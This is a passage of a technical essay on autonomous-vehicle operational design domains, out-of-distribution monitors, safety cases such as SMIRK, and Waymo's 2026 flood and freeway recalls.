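Even when people can read a domain's rules, someone still needs to check them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines a domain for a car that parks itself. It begins with thresholds for rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and light in lux, then uses decision trees to refine the boundaries from simulation records. One of the resulting rules puts a car above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another, with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, puts a car above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is no heavier than 1.84 cm/h. The two rules contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain within those limits. Taken literally, two further rules admit the car in heavier rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and exclude it when visibility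 is higher.

During operation, their system enters the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely the car's object detector is to work properly and how uncertain that estimate is. The shuttle could use a graded result like this to slow down before it has to stop. Somebody would still have to choose the probability at which it slows down.

### Shrinking the domain when a sensor degrades

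A vehicle can also exit its ODD when a sensor breaks, even if the weather and the street stay the same. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* treats the ODD as specific to one vehicle system and as changing whenever that system's sensors are altered.

*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposes that the vehicle carry a representation of its ODD and modify it according to what the system can currently do. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle keeps driving in a restricted part of its ODD and may complete its trip, whereas a simpler design would stop for every fault.

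Suppose the shuttle normally detects people at 25 metres, and a fault cuts this to 12. With one second of reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 13 metres to stop from 25 km/h but only 9.4 metres from 20 km/h. The monitor can lower the permitted speed to 20 km/h and leave the rest of the domain unchanged.

Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle and reported that it brought the vehicle closer to Level 4. This shows that engineers can build such a system. The company would still need separate evidence for each degraded mode, because a miss rate measured with a healthy camera is weak evidence of the rate with a faulty one. The shuttle also has to detect that a sensor has degraded. It is easy to detect a camera that sends no images, but a program that only counts frames will miss a greasy lens, because the camera keeps sending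 images.

### Attributes that only the detector can read

The company can buy instruments that measure light, rain and position independently of the neural network, but it has no such instrument for occlusion or pedestrian type. A program has to find a person before it can establish that the person is more than half hidden, and the component that finds people is the one whose safety the monitor is supposed to check.

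A monitor that relies on the detector's output fails when the detector misses someone. If a parked car hides 60% of a child and the detector reports her as partly hidden, the monitor can register an exit and the shuttle can slow down. If the detector misses her, the monitor receives an empty street as input and reports that all conditions are inside the ODD. Its record will contain only the exits that the detector caught, so a company that judges the monitor by that record will think it works.

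A second sensor weakens the dependence. A lidar can detect something about a metre tall moving behind the car without classifying it as a child. But the child may be hidden from both sensors, and the program that groups laser points into objects may drop a small cluster as noise. Running a vision-language model beside the detector would also help only partly, since Ünal and colleagues judged such models unfit to be a vehicle's only ODD sensor.

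The company can sometimes replace an attribute it cannot measure with one it can. It cannot measure how much of an unseen child is hidden, but it knows from the map where cars may park beside the road. If it limits the shuttle to 10 km/h along those stretches, the stopping distance, with the braking assumed above, falls from 13 metres to under 4. The shuttle still cannot tell whether a child is there, so it also drives slowly past parked cars that hide nobody.

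Conditions missing from the written ODD have no monitor, because every signal in the table checks a declared attribute. When a shop window reflects a pedestrian, the rain gauge, clock and map all give permitted values. Engineers can look for such cases by checking whether the camera image resembles the training data, which doesn't require naming the condition beforehand.

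## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An image can be unlike anything the shuttle's detector has learned even when every declared attribute has a permitted value, as with the reflection in the shop window. The shuttle therefore needs a second kind of runtime monitor, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which scores how much each camera image differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The alarm does not identify its cause, because a reflection and a smear on the lens may produce the same score.

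### Ways to score an image

The cheapest scores use the network's own output. A network that sorts images into classes computes a number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One common score is the largest of these probabilities. Another, the energy score, combines the logits directly:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

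A low value of either the largest class probability or the energy score flags an input as unlike the training data. Suppose one image produces logits of 10 and 2, and another produces 1 and −7. The largest probability is 99.97% in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy score is 10 for the first image and 1 for the second, which indicates that the second image gave the network little evidence for either class.

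These scores work only if the network is less confident about unfamiliar images, and often it is not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, scores of this type also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The scores can also reject an ordinary photograph that shows several objects, because the network may have low confidence in any single label.

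Confidence has a further weakness in pedestrian detection. The detector assigns a confidence score only to the boxes it draws, so a person it misses gets no score. Taylor and colleagues describe earlier work in which a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects.

Other monitors measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's feature space. If $e(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for image $x$, $\mu_c$ the average list for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

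$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little among the training images. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, average the features over the whole image, then use a simpler distance, to the 50th-nearest training image. Averaging suits fog, which affects every part of the image, but probably dilutes the effect of a small object in one corner.

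Distance-based detection fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish new objects from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Larger networks help, but only gradually. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues estimated that the best achievable AUROC on a difficult test was below 0.95, because the features of the two groups overlapped. No choice of distance can remove the error caused by that overlap.

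An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. Engineers train it on ordinary images and use the reconstruction error as the score:

$$r(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The method relies on the autoencoder rebuilding unfamiliar images badly. But a street in dense fog has little detail, so it may be easier to rebuild than the same street on a clear day. Li and colleagues found a related problem with models that estimate how probable an image is. Models that fitted the ordinary images better were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

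Whatever the score, somebody has to set the threshold. A conformal test sets it with $n$ calibration images that played no part in training. If $s_i$ are their scores, with higher values for stranger images, a new image receives the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}|}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 5\%$, the alarm sounds if no more than 49 of them are as strange as the new one. An ordinary image then triggers a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%, however poor the score is. Christensen and colleagues used the same reasoning to set the threshold of their computed domain.

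The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Calibration images from June and a new image from November do not satisfy this. The 5% false alarm rate is also an average, so if a tenth of the images come from lit nights, the monitor could raise false alarms on 32% of those and 2% of the rest and still meet the guarantee. Nor does the guarantee ensure that the monitor detects unusual images, since a monitor that scored images at random would satisfy it and detect 5% of them.

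### Outside the domain, unlike the data, or wrong

People often expect one alarm to answer three separate questions. The shuttle can meet almost any combination of answers.

| Situation | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Is the detector wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar-looking street one block beyond the geofence | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A man in a carnival costume, whom the detector finds | No | Yes | No |
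| A wheelchair user under a rain cape, whom it misses | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary child at dusk, whom it misses | No | No | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's real task is to reject the model's errors. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope, and any input outside that set out-of-model-scope. This term has a precise definition, unlike "out-of-distribution". When they brightened test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%, but there was no clear step at which the images had left the training distribution.

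One study tested how well detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images substitutes for detecting a network's errors. It combined three sets of small images with nine sets of outside images each. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. Since the source of every image was known, the study could simulate a perfect OOD monitor and count the errors it let through. Even for new classes, where the network cannot be right, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more for the other kinds of outside image, and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Six real monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on detecting outside images or errors.

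The 7% depends on the mixture of images, which would be much less favourable on the road. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images and on every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD monitor catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows a new class, ordinary images cause about 63 errors for every error caused by a new class, so the same monitor catches only about 1.6% of the errors.

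Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network gets right. Engineers usually fit it to all the training images, which trains the monitor to accept those the network gets wrong. This easy change raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Three monitors on a landing system

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor checks operating conditions against rules, an OOD monitor examines only the input, and an out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values or output. By this definition, the confidence and feature scores above are out-of-model-scope monitors when they come from the monitored network, although most researchers publish them as OOD methods.

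They built one monitor of each type for a network that finds runways in LARD's synthetic landing images.

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach cone.
- The OOD monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image, and rejects extreme values.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor records the range of the network's last-layer values for correct detections in training, and rejects detections outside it.

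The training set contained 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box badly or reported a runway that was not there. The first two columns below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
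|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But they also rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the error rate among the accepted images hardly fell. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance, with errors in 38% of the images it rejected. The researchers conclude that monitors that reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical systems.

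The ODD monitor correctly rejects images taken from outside the cone, because the safety claim does not cover an aircraft there even if the network finds the runway. This justification does not apply to the OOD monitor, which should reject only a few per cent of images like those it was fitted to. It rejected 19%, probably because images of 22 runways vary less than images of 79.

### Why most alarms are false

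Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when images unlike the training data are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unlike the training data, and a monitor detects 95% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 95 and falsely flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strange images | 95 | 5 |
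| 99,900 ordinary images | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. At ten images a second, the shuttle would receive a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which is still about 34 false alarms an hour.

Such alarms are useless as a signal to brake, but they help people choose which recordings to review, because strange images are 19 times as common among the images that trigger them as in the footage as a whole. The alarms are also more reliable when there is already another sign of trouble. For example, if one image in ten is strange, 68% of the alarms are real.

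In principle, averaging the score over several frames is an easy remedy. If the scores of ordinary and strange images follow bell curves of equal width, the curves for the monitor above have centres 3.3 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of four independent images halves the width, so the company can keep 95% detection with a false-alarm rate of about four in ten million. Nearly all alarms are then real.

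Consecutive frames are not independent, however. Between two frames the shuttle moves 70 centimetres, and the street, the sun and the drops on the glass stay almost the same. If an unusual mural gives one frame a strange score, it does the same to the next ten. With a correlation $\rho$ between the scores of any two frames, and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each, the variance of an average over $n$ frames is

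$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, averaging four frames lowers the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 3.8%, and 2.4% of alarms are real. Averaging more such frames cannot bring the false-alarm rate below 3.4%. Frames ten seconds apart would be less alike, but the shuttle would have driven more than 200 metres by the fourth.

Correlation between frames also undermines the conformal guarantee. If the company takes 999 calibration frames from ten trips, it has closer to ten independent observations than 999, and an eleventh trip under a different sky can produce false alarms throughout. The company should calibrate on one frame from each of many trips, then count alarms per trip in service.

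### Unknown objects on the road

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors for a network trained on the German street scenes of Cityscapes. One test set, Lost and Found, shows real hazards lying on the road. Another contains Cityscapes images to which a generator added foreign objects. The table gives the share of OOD images each monitor detected at a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images.

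| Monitor | Real road hazards | Painted-in objects | Heavy artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Nearest neighbours in the network's features | 22% | 9% | 12% |
| Gradients of the network | 57% | 6% | 94% |
| Features from Grounding DINO, with a density model | 84% | 98% | 100% |

The energy score detected less than the 5% that random alarms would have detected. Grounding DINO is a large network pretrained on varied images, separate from the one being monitored. The density model, a normalizing flow, learns how densely the training images fill each part of Grounding DINO's feature space. The strong result for this pair is partly due to selection, because Keser and colleagues tried many combinations and reported the best. On the road hazards, the same density model with a different pretrained network detected only 24%.

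An alarm for the whole image does not show where the unknown object is, so other methods mark unknown objects pixel by pixel. Schmidt and colleagues report results for two of these methods on the Lost and Found dataset. The better one, Prior2Former, reached an average precision of 66.6%. At the threshold that finds 95% of the object pixels, it also marked 16.8% of ordinary pixels, too many for a vehicle to brake for every marked patch.

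Comparisons of such methods also need to state whether each method trains on examples of foreign objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records this for each method it compares on SegmentMeIfYouCan, another benchmark of unknown road objects. Such training can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a set of outside images, its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than ten percentage points.

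### Fog that thickens slowly

Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog at three densities to Cityscapes images and measured how well a monitor separated foggy from clear images. They compared this with how well Prior2Former labelled the scenes, in mean IoU. The visibilities come from the fog formula used earlier.

| Visibility | AUROC of the monitor | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| About 780 m | 0.68 | 75.8% |
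| About 390 m | 0.87 | 73.6% |
| About 195 m | 0.985 | 68.5% |

The monitor barely detects the lightest fog. Schmidt and colleagues argue that missing it matters less because it does little harm, but another of their experiments weakens this argument. When they added the same fog to Lost and Found, the monitor's AUROC for the lightest level was only 0.605. At that level, U3HS, the weaker of the two methods for marking unknown objects, wrongly marked 45% of ordinary pixels, up from 26%.

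The landing study shows the same progression. At three severities of artificial fog, the OOD monitor rejected 40%, 79% and 95% of the images, while the network's error rate rose only from 24% to 29%. The monitor rejected 37%, 76% and 96% of the images the network got wrong, nearly the same as its rejection rates for all images. It therefore detected the fog but did not distinguish the foggy images the network would get wrong from those it would get right.

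All of these tests use fixed levels of fog. On the road, fog may thicken over twenty minutes, with each image almost identical to the one before. A monitor that compares images with recent ones may never register a change, and one that compares them with the training data responds only when the fog is already dense. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tested a gradual change, using images from a simulated aircraft as day turned to night. Its method repeatedly guesses which of two images is more recent, and keeps a running score that grows only if the guesses are better than chance. In 100 trials, it never failed to detect the change. One of the two methods it was compared with failed 34 times, and the other failed once.

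The shuttle company would have trouble using such a test, because the light fades every evening and dusk is inside the ODD. The test detects change, but the company would still need to know whether the detector can handle the new conditions.

### What a monitor's test data can support

A monitor's score depends largely on which images engineers choose to count as unlike the training data. The gradient-based monitor looks excellent if the test set contains heavy fog and useless if it contains painted-in objects. Schmidt and colleagues also tested images damaged by a patch of white pixels, but excluded the smallest patches from the analysis because the monitor did not reliably detect them. The strong correlation they report between damage and detection therefore holds only for the larger patches.

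Outside images usually come from another dataset, so the camera and streets differ too. Schmidt and colleagues' monitor achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on driving images from India and from two other datasets, but 0.845 on foggy copies of Cityscapes, where only the fog differed. Part of the higher scores may therefore reflect the change of camera. The same doubt applies to Lost and Found. A useful control would be to run the monitor on images of the same streets, taken with the same camera, but without the hazards. If it still raised alarms, something other than the hazards would be triggering them.

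Detectors that work on one kind of unfamiliar input also often do poorly on others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put everything else in a third class, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for that class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

Statistics cannot close this gap. If a monitor detects all 59 kinds of strange object in a random sample, the company can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such kinds. But nobody can draw a random sample of conditions that nobody has thought of. The company can imitate one by leaving a pedestrian type out of the training data, such as people pushing bicycles, and checking whether the monitor reacts to them. With four types, that gives only four trials, all of them on people the company already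 knew about. A claim that the evidence can support would be narrow:

On recordings from the shuttle's own camera, the monitor detected 84% of encounters with the 30 kinds of object on the test list and raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips.

The company should keep its allowance for unknown conditions at 0.4% of pedestrians until it has measured the monitor on strange encounters that turned up in service without anyone selecting them. If the monitor caught 84% of the cases in unlisted conditions, only 0.064% would remain, but the 84% applies to the 30 listed kinds, and the allowance covers the rest.

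## Assembling the claim and revising it after release

A safety case joins the shuttle company's written ODD, test results and monitors into one argument. The top claim could be this:

> On the city-centre route, inside the ODD, the detector misses no more than 0.5% of pedestrians, and the shuttle comes to a safe stop when it leaves the ODD.

The ODD is the context of the claim, so the company attaches its exact version to the claim, along with the versions of the detector and the camera. Engineers often draw the rest of the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical format with separate shapes for claims, context and evidence. The shuttle's tree could have three branches.

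| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that the company states |
|---|---|---|
| The test data cover the ODD | Number of people in each of the 216 cells, second labelling of a sample | Twelve cells contain only synthetic images, and the list of attributes may be too short |
| The detector meets the limit on those data | Miss rate in each cell at the threshold used in service, weighted by how often the cell occurs | The weights come from ten days of recording |
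| The shuttle recognises an exit and stops | Trials of the rain gauge, light sensor, map and brakes | Only the detector itself can read occlusion and pedestrian type |

The overall miss rate also has to stay within the 0.5% limit. The detector misses 0.3% of people in the cells the company has recorded, and 0.4% of encounters fall in cells it has never recorded. If the detector misses everyone in the unrecorded cells, the total exceeds the limit. The claim holds if the detector finds at least half of the people there. This is a modest assumption, but the company has to write it down and support it, for instance by training a detector without data from some of the recorded cells and then testing it on those cells.

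UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, sets two conditions for a valid argument, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). Evidence must support every claim, and that evidence must rest on factual, objective data. If a claim depends on a test that the company has not yet run, the argument fails the first condition.

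### The SMIRK safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several companies spent two years on the project. They followed AMLAS, the University of York's method, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

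The ODD is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then compares the area around the detection with the training images, and the car brakes only if the area resembles them. The team added this check because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do little about a car that brakes for no reason.

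The simulator offers eight human figures. Three went into the training data and another two into the developers' own tests. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the final verification, which engineers from a different company led. Cubes, cones and similar shapes represented objects that are not people.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
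|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images within 80 m with a correct detection | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The autoencoder brought the number within the limit by removing about 300 of them, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of people. Roughly half of the original false detections were of children whose boxes were badly placed, and braking for them would have been right.

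The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 rejected people, perhaps because none of the figures in the training data wore work clothes. All the rejections happened within 50 metres. If the worker appears at that range about as often as the child, in some 31,000 images, the system missed him in about 8% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which the system meets only as an average over the three figures. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for the worker.

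Ignoring unfamiliar objects is defensible in a car with an attentive driver. The same design would be dangerous in the driverless shuttle, which would keep driving towards anyone the autoencoder flagged as unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once it has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter. The shuttle company could reuse the structure of the argument, but the shuttle would have to respond to flagged objects instead of ignoring them.

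The team also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 possible combinations of values so that every pair of values was covered. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The perception component met all its requirements, but the car still hit her at 15.99 m/s.

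Borg and colleagues acknowledge much of what their safety case leaves unproven. They have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle, and they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one. The simulator contains only the objects they put there, so the system has been exposed to very few objects that are not people, and they consider how to specify such examples an open question. All their simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within 10 metres.

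An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes. The team therefore limited it to the area around each detection. None of the components they list checks whether the light or weather is within the ODD, so the case relies on the simulator to keep the car inside it.

They also found that companies were very reluctant to attach their names to the case for fear of liability, so they largely removed the record of who contributed what, which an assessor would need in a real safety case.

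### Where the doubt comes from

Older safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, assume that engineers can state what software must do and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. In a seminar abstract published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Simon Burton of the University of York argues that learned components challenge this assumption. Nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so part of the requirement exists only in the choice of training images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) attributes part of the uncertainty in safety assurance to the complexity of the models. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose extensions to conventional methods but say only that these may go some way towards closing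 the gap with conventional systems.

A company can at least keep doubt separate from bad news. Subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain claims, splits an opinion into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the usual values are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

If the shuttle handled its first four exits from the ODD correctly, belief is 0.67 and uncertainty 0.33. If it handled 38 of 40 correctly, belief is 0.90 and uncertainty only 0.05, despite the two failures. The company can update these values as it gains experience, which is the purpose of *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. The formula weights every event equally, so after a software update the company has to decide how much the old events still count.

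### An assessor's questions

An assessor can look for the places where such an argument usually breaks.

| Question | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|
| Who chose the cells, and had they seen the results? | Somebody merges a weak group with a strong one, and the average hides it |
| What is the worst result for any group of people? | The average passes while the system misses one group far too often, like SMIRK's construction worker |
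| Whom did the annotators leave unlabelled? | The test records no miss for a toddler in a pushchair |
| Which cells contain only synthetic images? | The detector fails on something the generator never draws |
| Where do the weights come from? | A new season or route raises the miss rate although the detector is the same |
| How many false alarms come with this miss rate? | The operator raises the threshold to stop needless braking, and the detector misses more people |
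| Which attributes can the vehicle not measure? | The vehicle leaves its ODD, and its own record shows no exit |
| What does the vehicle do after an alarm? | It recognises the hazard and drives on |
| Is the tested model the one in the vehicle? | A supplier replaces part of the network after the tests |
| What did the company take out of the ODD, and when? | It removed the conditions in which the detector had just failed |

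### Widening the domain

Suppose the shuttle company expands to a second city that has trams. Tram passengers step off into the road, so the company adds "tram stop" as a fourth type of road. The ODD grows from 216 cells to 288, and the 72 new cells need images of 1,440 people, at 20 per cell. The company can keep its images for the old cells, but it has to re-estimate the weights. It should also test a sample of the old cells in the new city, because its existing images come only from the first.

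Adding light snow as a fourth kind of precipitation also creates 72 cells, but snow affects more than the images. It hides the markings that define a crossing, and people walk in the road when nobody has cleared the pavement. It also lengthens the stopping distance. If the shuttle can brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 23 metres instead of 13 to stop from 25 km/h, so the detector has to find people further away. Training on snowy images produces a new detector, so the company has to repeat its tests in all 288 cells, including the dry ones.

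Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and begins each expansion with closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads. The company added California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It had to stop operating on them twice within a year.

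### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's defect report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the vehicle into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

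Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The defect was that on faster roads a vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

The interim remedy narrowed what Waymo calls the approved scope of operation but did not correct this behaviour. Waymo used weather limits and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a vehicle is likely to meet a flooded high-speed road, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the company described the measures as refining its operations during intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

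The robotaxi detected the flood, so a measurement of its perception component's miss rate on floods would have counted this case as a success. In the argument for automated trucks by Loba and colleagues, a vehicle has to classify the condition, recognise that it is leaving its domain and then stop. The robotaxi completed at least part of the first step but did not stop. It may also have judged the water too shallow to matter, which would be partly a perception problem. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty, so the filing does not establish whether this happened.

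The remedy also shows that a practical boundary is one based on conditions the operator can know before a trip starts. Waymo could have written "no flooded roads" into its domain, but a vehicle can detect a flood only when it reaches one. The company therefore based the boundary on heavy rain and low-lying roads, which excludes many dry roads along with the flooded ones.

The new boundary may also have been too loose at first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because vehicles were entering flooded streets. If that is right, the 20 April limits did not keep every vehicle off flooded streets.

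### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described a defect that lay partly in how its software recognised roadworks. In April, six of its vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo took its vehicles off freeways again and recalled 3,871 of them. It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

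The fix did not last, and Waymo's vehicles were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere. By 30 November it had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, again with no remedy yet except to stay off freeways. It also recalled the same vehicles for failing to stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault it had already corrected in software.

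A closed lane is hard to exclude from an operational design domain because it can appear overnight on a road the vehicle is allowed to use. Waymo can map planned roadworks, but not a police car slowing traffic. Road type was the only boundary it could enforce with certainty, so it had to exclude all freeways because of a few closed lanes.

The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. The reports do not mention a required number. To be 95% confident, for example, that its vehicles enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Simulation can add cases, but only of the kinds of closure that Waymo's engineers reproduce.

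### What approving authorities require

In all the main sets of rules, the manufacturer proposes the domain and an authority examines it, but the authorities have different powers.

| Rules | The manufacturer's domain |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Use only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions. The manufacturer declares further limits, and the authority assesses them |
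| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Not yet in force. Approval rests mainly on the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer describes the ODD in its application. Approval covers predefined areas, fixed routes between hubs and automated parking |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself. The government planned full implementation for 2027 |
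| US federal rules | No approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can act on defects afterwards |
| California | The company states the ODD when it applies for a permit, and the DMV can restrict the permit |

An authority can redraw a domain itself. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's existing deployment permit. Service on surface streets continued. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) attributes the DMV's power to impose such a targeted restriction to rules it adopted on 28 April. An authority that could only grant or withdraw a whole permit would have to choose between stopping Waymo's entire driverless service in the state and leaving the vehicles on the freeway.

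Apart from duties to detect an exit from the ODD, these rules leave most of the detail to the manufacturer. None sets a minimum number of test images for each condition or lists the attributes that every ODD must contain. An assessor therefore has little legal guidance for judging whether 216 cells are the right ones.

### Shrinking the domain until the claim is true

A sceptic might object that a developer can make any claim true by excluding every condition in which the system fails. SMIRK partly supports this objection, because its claim covers a country road with one pedestrian and no other traffic, a situation so rare that a true claim about it protects almost nobody.

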